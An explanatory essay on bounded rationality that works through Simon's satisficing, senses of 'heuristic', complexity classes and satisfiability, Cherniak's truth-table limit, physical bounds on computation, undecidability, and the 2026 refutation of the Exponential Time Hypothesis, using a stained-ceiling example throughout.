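# Bounded rationality and the need for heuristics: why no finite reasoner can evaluate every argument

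## What would it take to evaluate every argument?

Bounded rationality is the rationality of a reasoner with limited time, memory and information. The American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon developed the idea in the 1950s to challenge economic theories that assumed decision-makers knew everything relevant and calculated without effort. It has since spread to psychology, philosophy and computer science, and it applies to beliefs as well as actions. Judging a claim on all the arguments, taken literally, requires exhaustive evaluation, which means examining every possible argument for and against the claim before judging it. An argument here is a finite set of premises, a conclusion, and the steps said to lead from the premises to the conclusion. No finite reasoner can examine every argument for and against everything it believes, so it has to choose which ones to examine. Most such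 choices rely on heuristics, procedures that save effort by ignoring some possibilities or information but don't guarantee the best answer.

Suppose a brown stain appears on a kitchen ceiling, and someone claims the water is coming from the bathroom above. Judging that claim by every argument for and against it involves four tasks.

One task is to find the arguments. Some are obvious, such as that the stain lies under the bath and seems to spread after showers. But almost anything the householder believes could be a premise, alone or combined with other beliefs, including the age of the pipes, the last water bill and a remark by the previous owner. In the thirteenth century the Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull built a device to find arguments mechanically. *Heuristics, History of* (Hertwig and Pachur, 2015) describes six concentric discs, one for each basic class of argument, with nine attributes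 to a class. Turning the discs against each other produced every combination. If a combination takes one attribute from each disc, there are 9⁶, or 531,441, combinations, and a debater would still have to work out which were any good.

Evaluating an argument means checking its steps. "The stain is under the bath, so the water comes from the bath" has a gap, because water can run along a joist before it drips. Closing the gap requires a further premise about the joists, and a long argument may have many such gaps.

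The premises need checking too, against everything else the householder believes. Suppose the householder believes that the stain grows only when someone uses the bath, that nobody used the bath last week, and that the stain grew last week. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but all three cannot, so comparing beliefs in pairs would miss the conflict. A full test has to check all the beliefs together, and the philosopher Christopher Cherniak calculated that even for a modest set of beliefs, a very fast computer working through a truth table would need longer than the universe has existed.

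The last step is to weigh the arguments together. If it rained on the same days as the showers, the growth of the stain on those days supports a leaking roof about as well as a leaking bath, so the argument for the bath, which had looked strong, loses most of its force. Because arguments affect each other, nobody can score them one at a time and add up the scores. People find even simple weighing hard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, they often turn to simplifying heuristics once a judgement involves more than three cues.

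The tasks also add to one another, because checking a premise means looking for arguments for and against it, and those arguments have premises of their own.

### Three ideal reasoners

Philosophers and economists often ask what an ideal reasoner would conclude. The answer depends on which human limits they remove, so we need to distinguish three versions of the ideal reasoner.

A logically omniscient reasoner believes every logical consequence of what it believes. The theorist stipulates that it has these beliefs, without requiring it to work them out. Most formal models of judgement and decision make this assumption, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that someone who had to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory of subjective probability, even if the computing cost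 more than the prize. Savage suspected that any attempt to allow for the cost of thinking within the theory would end in paradox, though he could not prove it, and others have since proposed several solutions. A logically omniscient reasoner can still be ignorant of facts that its beliefs do not settle. For example, its beliefs about the ceiling may not settle whether a pipe has cracked.

A reasoner with unlimited time and memory still computes one step after another, as a person or a computer does. It will complete any finite search, however long, but it may fail to reach an answer, because some questions are undecidable, meaning that no method always halts with the right answer. The philosophers Kevin Kelly and Oliver Schulte argued in 1995 that a seemingly harmless rule like "disbelieve whatever contradicts the evidence" can be impossible to follow even with unlimited computing, because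 a reasoner may be unable to detect the contradiction.

The remaining version could perform as many steps a second as physics permits, but with finite energy and memory. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat, and David Wolpert has extended the result to computation more generally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that all rationality is bounded. That seems right, but the conclusion is weak on its own, because the minimum energy needed for each step is tiny and becomes an obstacle only if the number of steps is enormous.

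### Simon's case against "economic man"

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes the "economic man" of traditional theory, who has clear and ample knowledge of his circumstances, has stable preferences, and can calculate which available action would best satisfy them. According to Simon, someone choosing this way must be able to specify every possible outcome of every action. He must put a definite value on each outcome and rank all of them consistently, however different they are. He must also know which outcome each action will bring or, in the usual treatment of risk, assign a probability to each possible outcome.

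Simon's objection was empirical. He saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform, or could perform, these calculations in any situation of some complexity. He admitted that introspection could not settle the question, since the unconscious might make better decisions than the conscious mind. He also acknowledged that he had little evidence himself and relied on common experience. In one rough trial with chess, he estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves from a middle-game position allows about 10²⁴ variations. By looking for moves that led to clearly won positions, instead of for the best move, he could examine fewer than 100 lines of play. He tried this on only two positions, so the figures are mainly illustrative.

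The alternative he proposed is now called satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best. In his example, someone selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it. Psychologists call such a threshold an aspiration level. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, which makes the search likely to end.

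A seller would of course rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but Simon pointed out that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. In an appendix, he worked out the ideal acceptance price for that case. Today's acceptance price should equal the price the seller can expect if the house does not sell today and he sets his later acceptance prices in the best way. If there is a final day on which the house is certain to sell, the seller can calculate backwards from that day. But the calculation needs almost complete information about the probabilities of all future offers. Simon suggested that a seller without that information starts high and adjusts the price in response to the offers he gets, until he accepts one, without calculating any probabilities.

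Many economists have preferred to describe such a seller as an optimiser who takes the costs of searching and thinking into account. Simon had already considered this. He wrote that if those costs were measurable, one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence, but that the chooser does not in general know them. This is a strong answer if the theory is meant to describe how people decide. It has less force against economists who follow Milton Friedman and ask only whether people behave *as if* they were optimising, since on that view it does not matter how the chooser reaches a decision.

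In his 1955 paper, Simon dealt with the chooser and promised a sequel on the environment. The sequel, published in 1956, introduced the word "satisfice". The biologist Nigel Franks describes the sequel as a detailed model of a hypothetical organism foraging for the food it needs to survive. Competition Policy International, a journal that reprinted the 1955 paper, traces the phrase "bounded rationality" to Simon's 1957 collection *Models of Man*. Economists were slow to take up these ideas. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, found only 35 citations of the 1955 paper up to 1969.

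In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) distinguished two ways to satisfice. One can simplify the world until the best solution is computable, or keep a more realistic picture and accept a solution that is good enough. Both methods apply to beliefs as well as actions. The householder might treat the bath and the roof as the only possible causes and compare them thoroughly, or leave the list of causes open and stop at the first explanation that fits the position and timing of the stain. Both methods leave most of the possible arguments unexamined.

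### What "heuristic" means

The word comes from the Greek *heuriskein*, to find out or discover, and researchers have used it in at least three senses.

In mathematics, and later in computer science, a heuristic is a method for finding a solution without exploring every possibility. According to Hertwig and Pachur, interest in such methods grew as people realized that mechanical schemes like Llull's, and Leibniz's grander plan for an algorithm that could solve any problem, led to combinatorial explosion, in which adding a few elements produces too many combinations to list. In 1945, the mathematician George Pólya advised students to look for an analogous problem, or to take a problem apart and recombine the pieces. Allen Newell and Simon wrote a more exact rule into their computer program, the General Problem Solver. The program compared the current state with the goal, worked first on the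 most important difference between them, then moved to the next.

In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used "heuristic" in a different sense, to mean a mental shortcut that people use in place of logic or probability theory. They detected these shortcuts mainly through the errors that resulted. In one of their problems, 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was Blue. In 100 such accidents, the witness would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Blue cabs and mistake 17 of the 85 Green cabs for Blue. Of the 29 cabs the witness called Blue, 12 would be Blue, so the probability that the cab was Blue is about 41%. The most common answer was 80%, which ignores how rare Blue cabs are. Some critics reply that the right answer depends on a theory of how witnesses behave, which the problem does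 not include.

In the study of simple decision rules, led by the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, "heuristic" does not imply error. In *Heuristic decision making*, Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011) define heuristics as efficient processes that "ignore part of the information", and they treat how well each one works as a question for experiments. One example is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more homelessness. Someone using the rule checks clues in order of reliability, decides by the first one that distinguishes the two cities, and ignores the rest.

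The difference in tone reflects a disagreement about the standard of rationality. According to Artinger and colleagues, Kahneman and Tversky assumed that the conditions of classical rational choice hold and treated departures from it as lapses, while Simon studied situations in which those conditions fail. He insisted that bounded rationality "is not irrationality". Defining a heuristic as a method that saves effort but doesn't guarantee a correct answer fits all three senses, because the definition doesn't specify how often the answer is wrong.

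### The vocabulary of complexity

Whether evaluating every argument is laborious or infeasible depends on how the work grows with the number of beliefs. Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, provides the terms for describing that growth.

A *problem* is a general question, and an *instance* is one case of it. "Do these two whole numbers share a divisor greater than 1?" is a problem, and the pair 100 and 63 is an instance. The size of an instance, n, is roughly the length of its description, here the number of digits. Euclid's method divides the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is 0. For 100 and 63, the remainders are 37, 26, 11, 4, 3, 1 and 0. The last nonzero remainder is the largest shared divisor, so these two numbers share no divisor greater than 1. Euclid's method takes at most 500 divisions for two 100-digit numbers,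 by the bound given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. By contrast, the crudest way to find the factors of a single 100-digit number, trying every smaller number in turn, can take nearly 10¹⁰⁰ divisions.

The work in Euclid's method grows *polynomially*, which means it rises no faster than some fixed power of the number of digits n, such as n² or n³. The work of trying every divisor grows *exponentially*, like a fixed number raised to the power n, so each additional digit multiplies the work.

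| | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² steps | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| n³ steps | 1,000 | 125,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2ⁿ steps | 1,024 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion a second | a millionth of a second | 13 days | 40 trillion years |

At n = 10 there is almost nothing to choose between n³ and 2ⁿ, which is why small examples can mislead.

Instances of the same size can differ in difficulty. Someone looking for a name in an unsorted list of 100 names may find it on the first look or the last. Theorists usually rate a method by its *worst case*, which here is 100 looks. The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time even in the worst case. The shared-divisor problem is in P.

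*Satisfiability*, or *SAT*, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Let B stand for "the bath leaks", R for "the roof leaks" and S for "the stain grows after showers". The formula "(B or R) and (not-B or S) and not-S" is satisfiable because it is true when R is true and B and S are false. A formula with n letters has 2ⁿ possible assignments, so this one has only 8. Checking a proposed assignment is quick, even if finding it took a long time. SAT therefore belongs to *NP*, the class of problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence that a polynomial method can check.

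For problems in *coNP*, every "no" answer has such a certificate. One example is the question of whether a formula is true under all assignments, since a single assignment that makes it false proves the answer is "no". Two of the householder's tasks belong to these classes when the beliefs are simple enough to write as formulas of this kind. Checking whether a set of beliefs can all be true is SAT. Checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises is a coNP problem, because one case with true premises and a false conclusion is enough for a "no".

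A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial method can translate every problem in NP into it, so a fast way of solving it would give a fast way of solving them all. SAT is NP-hard, and so is finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. If P is smaller than NP, as a famous conjecture holds, no polynomial method solves any NP-hard problem. SAT and the round-trip problem are then intractable, meaning that they can be solved in principle but not in polynomial time.

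Artinger and colleagues also call chess intractable, with its roughly 10¹²⁰ possible games, but they use the word more loosely. In the strict sense, intractability concerns how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size, so it can apply to chess on a board of n by n squares. Ordinary chess has a single board size and a fixed number of positions, but there are too many for a player to examine them all.

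## How fast do the possibilities multiply?

Suppose the householder with the stained ceiling has 40 beliefs that might bear on where the water comes from. They form 780 pairs, 9,880 sets of three and 658,008 sets of five. There are 2⁴⁰ sets of all sizes, or about 1.1 trillion, because each belief can be either in a set or out of it. Each new belief therefore doubles the total. At one set a second, the householder would need about 35,000 years to check them all.

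This count exaggerates the difficulty, since few real arguments have 20 premises. A householder who considered only arguments with up to five premises would face about 760,000 sets, which a computer could handle easily. But people have far more than 40 beliefs. Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, roughly estimated that an adult's general knowledge has 100,000 entries. Even with the five-premise limit, that many entries form about 8 × 10²² sets, and a computer examining a billion sets a second would need 2.6 million years.

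Deductive arguments allow another shortcut, because if three premises prove a conclusion, adding a fourth cannot undo the proof. To find out only whether any of the 40 beliefs prove that the bath is leaking, someone can therefore test all 40 together and ignore the smaller sets. This doesn't work for weaker arguments, in which a new premise can change what the others support, as the news about the rain did for the argument from the showers. Even for deductive arguments, the single test of all 40 beliefs may take a very long time.

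The number of possible arguments also multiplies with each step. If a reasoner can draw any of b conclusions at each step, there are bᵈ possible chains of d steps. With ten choices at each step, there are 1,000 chains of three steps and 10²⁰ chains of twenty. Halving the choices to five reduces the number of twenty-step chains by a factor of about a million, but still leaves about 95 trillion.

The best-known count of this kind is the American mathematician Claude Shannon's estimate for chess, in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 10³ possibilities. A game of 40 such pairs then has about 10¹²⁰ variations. Shannon wrote that a machine calculating one variation every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his figures imply more than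 10¹⁰⁶ years. Because the rules end every game after a finite number of moves, a player with unlimited time could work backwards from all the possible endings. Shannon imagined that two such players would know the result before the first move, so one of them would immediately resign or offer a draw.

Many sequences of chess moves lead to the same position, and Shannon estimated that there are only about 10⁴³ positions. A dictionary giving the right move for each position would allow perfect play, but it would still be far too large to compile. Many lines of argument may likewise lead to the same conclusion. The formula bᵈ counts each line separately, so a reasoner that remembers the conclusions it has already reached may have much less to do than the formula suggests.

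### Cherniak's truth table

A truth table lists every combination of true and false for a set of simple propositions, with one combination per line. The householder has three conflicting beliefs about last week: the stain grew, nobody used the bath, and the stain grows only when someone uses the bath. These beliefs involve two simple propositions, so the table has four lines.

| "The stain grew" | "Someone used the bath" | Beliefs that this line makes false |
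|---|---|---|
| true | true | nobody used the bath |
| true | false | the stain grows only when someone uses the bath |
| false | true | the stain grew; nobody used the bath |
| false | false | the stain grew |

At least one belief is false on every line, so the three cannot all be true. The method always works, but each additional independent proposition doubles the number of lines.

Cherniak applied this doubling to an assumption common in philosophy. In the tradition of W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, anyone interpreting other people has to treat their beliefs as logically consistent, apart from confusions they could correct. To see what maintaining that consistency by truth table would take, Cherniak imagined an ideal computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. Taking the proton's diameter as 10⁻¹³ centimetres, he calculated that the computer would check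 2.9 × 10²³ lines a second. If it had been running since the big bang, which he put at 20 billion years ago, it would have checked fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ lines. The table for 138 independent propositions has more than 3 × 10⁴¹, so the computer would not have finished it.

Physicists now have better values for both measurements. The universe is 13.797 billion years old, according to the review *The Cosmological Parameters (2025)* (2026). Miller (2026) reports in *The Proton Radius Puzzle* that the proton's radius is about 0.84 × 10⁻¹³ centimetres, which makes its diameter about 1.68 × 10⁻¹³ centimetres. The computer therefore has less time than Cherniak allowed and needs longer for each line. It would have checked about 7.8 × 10⁴⁰ lines by now, enough for 135 propositions but not for 136. Finishing the table for 136 would take another 1.7 billion years.

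The exact measurements hardly affect the limit. For years physicists could not explain why some experiments gave a proton radius of 0.84 femtometers and others 0.88, a gap that Miller says startled them, but either radius gives a limit of 135 propositions. Each added proposition doubles the number of lines in the table, so a computer twice as fast could handle only one more. A computer a million times as fast could handle 155.

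The example makes the task look harder than it often is. A computer testing for consistency can stop at the first line that makes all the beliefs true, so it needs to complete the table only if the beliefs conflict. The example also assumes that the computer can't divide the work. If the 138 propositions fell into thirteen groups of ten and one of eight, and no belief connected one group with another, the computer would need only fourteen small tables with a total of 13,568 lines. Cherniak doubted that anyone could divide a whole mind so neatly, because beliefs about one subject bear on beliefs about others. But he accepted that people keep some of their beliefs apart, and thought this useful because it stops errors from spreading.

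He complained more broadly that theorists test their models of the mind on very small cases and assume the models will work at full size. He estimated general knowledge at 100,000 entries, and a truth table that treated each entry as an independent proposition would need more than 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰ lines.

### The physical limits of computation

Cherniak's computer is a single device that checks one line at a time. Many computers working in parallel might do better, but how much better depends on how much computing a given quantity of matter can do.

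The mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962) that no computer or living thing can process more than about 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second for each gram of its mass. A computer has to represent information physically, for example by energy levels. By Einstein's equation, a computer of mass m has at most mc² of energy for this, where c is the speed of light. Bremermann took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that measuring energy more finely takes longer, so that in a time t the computer can distinguish at most mc²t/h units of energy, where h is Planck's constant. The limit follows if each unit carries one bit. It is the same whether the computer does one thing at a time or many at once.

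Bremermann calculated that a computer as massive as the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process no more than about 10⁹³ bits. A grid of 100 by 100 black or white cells already has about 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns. He concluded that faster computing alone would not remove programmers' difficulties with pattern recognition and theorem proving. He called the limit a conjecture and admitted that his argument did not cover every complication.

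Physicists have largely disputed his use of the uncertainty principle, according to the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017). Seth Lloyd (2002), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, relied instead on the Margolus–Levitin theorem. Under this theorem, a quantum system with average energy E needs a time of at least h/4E to change into a completely distinguishable state, as when a bit flips from 0 to 1. If every operation involves such a change, the system can perform at most 4E/h operations a second. Spreading the energy over many processors doesn't raise the total, because each one runs proportionally more slowly. Lloyd applied this limit to all the matter in the observable universe and found that it could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations on about 10⁹⁰ bits since the big bang.

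If checking a line took only one operation, a computer made from the whole observable universe could have finished the truth table for 398 propositions, but not for 399. Lloyd estimated only to within a factor of ten or so, which changes the result by three or four propositions. The next table uses the same generous assumption for the other computers, counting each operation or each bit processed as one line checked.

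| Computer | Lines checked | Largest table finished |
|---|---|---|
| All computers built up to about 2001, by Lloyd's high estimate | 2 × 10³¹ | 103 propositions |
| Cherniak's computer, with current measurements | 7.8 × 10⁴⁰ | 135 propositions |
| Cherniak's computer, with his own measurements | 1.8 × 10⁴¹ | 137 propositions |
| Earth-sized computer at Bremermann's limit | 10⁹³ | 308 propositions |
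| The observable universe, by Lloyd's bound | 10¹²⁰ | 398 propositions |

Real computers compute far less than their energy would allow. One reason, according to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), is that each logic gate in a conventional computer has to move millions of electrons.

*Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) casts doubt on this bound. It describes a quantum system that carries out a long series of operations while passing through only a few completely distinguishable states. The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how fast the system passes through those states, but the number of operations performed along the way can be arbitrarily large. Jordan concluded that energy alone does not limit the speed of computing. A limit needs further assumptions, such as assumptions about how densely matter can store information and how fast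 signals can travel.

Lloyd's figure is therefore an estimate that depends on assumptions about physics, and a better theory might raise it. But it would have to rise enormously to make much difference to truth tables. If the universe could perform 10³⁰ times as many operations as Lloyd estimated, it could finish the table for only 498 propositions.

### Finding an answer without listing the possibilities

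All these calculations concern brute-force search, which means testing the possibilities one by one. A large number of possibilities makes this hopeless, but another method may still find the answer easily.

Shannon gave the example of Nim, in which players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player can tell who is winning by writing the size of each pile in binary, one above another, and counting the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 give 011, 100 and 101. The middle column has a single one, so the player about to move can win by taking two matches from the pile of three. The rule is just as easy to apply to piles of thousands of matches, although nobody could list all the ways such a game could go.

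A better method can greatly reduce the number of steps and still leave it growing exponentially. The obvious way to find the shortest round trip through n cities is to try all n! orders, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. For 20 cities that is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method, published by Richard Bellman in 1962, that solves smaller versions of the problem, stores the results and combines them. The method takes on the order of 2ⁿn² steps, or about 420 million for 20 cities. Some cases are easier still, even though the number of possible trips is the same. Szymanik and Verbrugge (2018) point out in *Tractability and the computational mind* that the problem is trivial if all the cities lie on a circle, because the shortest trip goes round the circle.

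Sorting shows how a method can avoid checking every possibility. A pack of 52 cards has 52! possible orders, or about 8 × 10⁶⁷, so Cherniak's computer could never find the right one by trying them in turn. A person can sort the pack in an afternoon at most. One way is to treat each card as a pile and merge the piles in pairs, round after round, until one pile remains. The person merges two sorted piles by comparing their top cards, taking the lower one, and repeating until both piles are gone. Each round roughly halves the number of piles, so six rounds are enough, and each needs fewer than 52 comparisons, for a total of fewer than 312. Sorting n cards this way takes at most about n log₂ n comparisons.

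The method is fast because each comparison rules out a huge number of orders at once. The first comparison of two cards eliminates half of the 52! orders, without anyone having to list them. Checking a line of a truth table in the ordinary way eliminates only that line. A faster test of consistency would have to eliminate many lines at once, and we can't tell from the number of lines alone whether any method can always do this quickly.

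## Is there a shortcut that avoids the search?

The householder can test the three conflicting beliefs about last week as a SAT problem by writing them as one formula. If G stands for "the stain grew" and U for "someone used the bath", the formula is "G and not-U and (not-G or U)". The last part is the belief that the stain grows only when someone uses the bath.

The same test can show whether a conclusion follows. To check whether "someone used the bath" follows from "the stain grew" and "the stain grows only when someone uses the bath", the householder adds the denial of the conclusion, not-U, to the two premises. This gives the formula above, which no assignment makes true, so the conclusion follows. A fast test of consistency would therefore also be a fast test of whether conclusions follow, and vice versa.

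The householder can find the conflict in this formula without a truth table, because G has to be true, which forces U to be true, and that contradicts not-U. Following chains like this shows whether any formula is consistent if each of its parts links at most two propositions. The householder supposes that some proposition is true and follows the consequences. If they lead to a contradiction, the householder supposes that the proposition is false, and if that also leads to a contradiction, the beliefs conflict. A supposition that leads to no contradiction can be kept for good, because it makes every part of the formula it touches true and leaves the other parts unchanged. For 138 propositions, this takes at most 276 chains. Computer scientists call this problem 2-SAT, and it is in P.

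The shortcut fails when beliefs link three propositions. "If the stain grew, the bath or the roof leaks" becomes "not-G or B or R". Making G true leaves "B or R", which doesn't settle which of the two is true, so the method has to try one possibility and may have to come back for the other. In 3-SAT, the formula is made of parts called clauses, each joining at most three propositions or their denials with "or". Longer clauses can be split to fit this limit by adding extra letters. For example, "A or B or C or D" becomes "(A or B or X) and (not-X or C or D)".

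Even so, 3-SAT doesn't require a full truth table. The mathematician John D. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a method that Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer published in 1985. It branches on the possible ways to make a clause true and skips the combinations that make it false. Its running time grows like 1.618ⁿ, where n is the number of propositions, multiplied by the length of the formula. For Cherniak's 138 propositions, 1.618ⁿ is about 7 × 10²⁸, while the truth table has more than 3 × 10⁴¹ lines. If his imaginary computer could follow a branch as quickly as it checked a line, it would finish in under three days, provided that no belief linked more than three propositions. His calculation therefore applies to truth tables and not to this faster method, but with 198 propositions even the faster method would take longer than his 20 billion years.

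### Why so many problems are satisfiability in disguise

In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that every problem in NP can be translated into SAT in polynomial time. Leonid Levin independently reached an equivalent result in the Soviet Union, and the result is now called the Cook–Levin theorem.

The proof starts from the program that checks certificates for a problem in NP. The program's run can be written as a grid, with a row for each step and a column for each memory cell. On the simple computers that theorists use, each cell's content depends only on that cell and its neighbours one step earlier.

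The translation gives a letter to every statement such as "at step 7, cell 12 holds a 1". It adds clauses requiring each square of the grid to hold exactly one symbol, and each row to follow from the row above by the program's rules. More clauses put the instance in the first row, with the certificate's cells left open, and require the last row to contain the answer "yes". An assignment that satisfies all these clauses is a complete record of the program accepting some certificate, so the formula is satisfiable exactly when a good certificate exists.

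The formula is also short enough to write. A run of 1,000 steps can use only about 1,000 cells, so the grid has about a million squares, and each needs a fixed number of letters and clauses. Writing the formula doesn't require finding the certificate, which is left to whoever solves the formula.

The theorem makes consistency a much more demanding standard than it seems. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups. Someone with a fast consistency test could quickly find out whether such a group exists by adding the belief that it does to the full list of friendships and testing for a conflict. Fortnow says tens of thousands of problems are equivalent in this way,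 so a reasoner that could always notice quickly when its simple beliefs conflicted could solve all of them quickly too.

### Limits that do not depend on P ≠ NP

The case for intractability so far rests on the conjecture that P is smaller than NP. Several other limits on reasoning are proven theorems.

One concerns *first-order logic*, which adds "every", "some", and symbols for properties and relations. These additions capture the structure of "every leaking pipe wets some joist", which is lost when a single letter stands for a whole statement, as B does for "the bath leaks". In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a method that would always tell whether a first-order formula is logically valid. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no such method exists.

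The modern version of Turing's argument supposes that a program H can determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. A programmer could then write a program D that reads the text of another program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D runs for ever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. If D receives its own text, H's output is a prediction about D itself, and D does the opposite. H is therefore wrong whichever output it gives, so it cannot exist.

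First-order sentences can describe a program's run much as the Cook–Levin formula does, but with no limit on the number of steps. The premises give the program's rules and input, and the conclusion is "at some step, the program stops". The conclusion follows from the premises exactly when the program stops. A method that could always tell whether a first-order conclusion follows from its premises could therefore serve as H.

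Kurt Gödel had shown a few years earlier that every first-order conclusion that follows from its premises has a proof, so a reasoner who goes through all possible proofs in order of length will eventually find one. If the conclusion does not follow, the search never ends, and no method can always determine in advance whether a search will end.

Undecidability also requires that there be no fixed limit on how many things the beliefs are about. If the householder's beliefs concern exactly 30 pipes, "every pipe leaks" means "pipe 1 leaks and pipe 2 leaks", and so on up to pipe 30. The question then becomes SAT again. Claims about all numbers or all future times don't reduce in this way.

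Other theorems show that some questions are decidable but intractable. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the *time hierarchy theorem*, which states that a computer given sufficiently more time can solve problems it could not solve before. The proof adds a time limit to Turing's argument. A program, D, reads the text of another program, n characters long, and runs that program with that text as input for up to 2ⁿ steps. D then gives the opposite answer, or "no" if the time runs out. Any program that runs in polynomial time will finish within 2ⁿ steps once its text is long enough, and a programmer can lengthen the text by adding comments. D and the polynomial-time program then give different answers on that text, so D solves a problem that no polynomial-time program solves.

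That problem is artificial, but theorists have translated problems like it into more familiar ones. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein did this for chess on an n-by-n board, proving that no polynomial-time method can always tell who wins. Their rules allow a game to last exponentially many moves. If a version of the fifty-move rule kept every game to a polynomial length, the proof would no longer work, and the problem would fall in a class that no one has proved to be larger than P.

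Simple arithmetic can be harder still. *Presburger arithmetic* consists of statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication, such as "every number is either some number added to itself, or one more than that". In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger found a method for deciding whether any such statement is true. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that, for some constant c and all large enough n, every such method takes more than 2 to the power 2ᶜⁿ steps on some statement of length n. This bound grows faster than an ordinary exponential. If c were 1, it would be 65,536 steps at n = 4 and about 10⁷⁷ at n = 8.

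All these limits would hold even if P equaled NP. They are worst-case results, though, and the hardest statements encode long computations, unlike most arithmetic in everyday arguments. For simple beliefs about baths and roofs, the main argument for intractability still depends on SAT being hard.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

Until October 2026, most theorists believed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a stronger claim than P ≠ NP that Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that, for some constant c greater than 0, every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of propositions. Researchers had repeatedly reduced the base of the exponential, from 2 to 1.618 and later to about 1.307. The hypothesis implied that they could not get it arbitrarily close to 1.

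The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. OpenAI announced a method that refutes it on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic followed with its own. An internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October without human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies published computer-checked proofs. Shorter proofs soon followed. John Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports an 18-page one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

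2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ means 2 raised to a power whose ratio to n shrinks toward zero as n grows. The power √n qualifies because it is a tenth of n when n is 100 and a hundredth when n is 10,000, but n/100 does not because it is always a hundredth of n. Fortnow gives OpenAI's bound in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, the number of steps is at most 2 raised to a constant times n × log log n ÷ √(log n). The method also counts the satisfying assignments, and it works for clauses of any fixed maximum length, not only three.

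The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. The table below takes the constant as 1 and logarithms to base 2.

| Number of propositions (n) | Power of 2, as a fraction of n |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁶, or 65,536 | 1 |
| 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.75 |
| 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ | 0.5 |
| 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸ | 0.31 |
| 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, or about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ | 0.06 |

The actual method does worse than this. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculated from the paper's own settings that the version achieving the stated bound still tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ (about 10³⁹⁴⁵⁶) variables and clauses. By Lloyd's estimate, the observable universe can register only about 10⁹⁰ bits, so no computer could even store a formula large enough for the method to help. Anthropic's threshold also appears to be out of reach. In *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*,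 the reporter Taylor Voss (2026) wrote that, according to Anthropic's own analysis, its method overtakes brute force only at some point above 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables.

For a householder or Cherniak's computer, the new methods therefore change nothing, and the 1985 method is far better. The new methods matter for theory, because books and papers written before October 2026 often assume that 3-SAT is exponentially hard, and many derive further results from that assumption. One such result, that no method for finding k people who all know each other can do much better than trying every group, has lost its support, though Fortnow points out that it may still be true. A text that calls SAT intractable needs no correction if it assumes only P ≠ NP, because the running time of the new methods still grows faster than any polynomial.

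The refutation also doesn't extend to every problem in NP. Translating a problem into 3-SAT takes only polynomial time, but it may produce many more letters than the problem had elements. A natural translation of the round trip through 100 cities uses 10,000 letters, one for each statement of the form "city 12 comes seventh". Even a 3-SAT method that took only 1.01ⁿ steps for n letters would need about 10⁴³ steps to solve it. According to Computational Complexity, the best methods for the round-trip problem still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, which is only about 10³⁰ steps for 100 cities.

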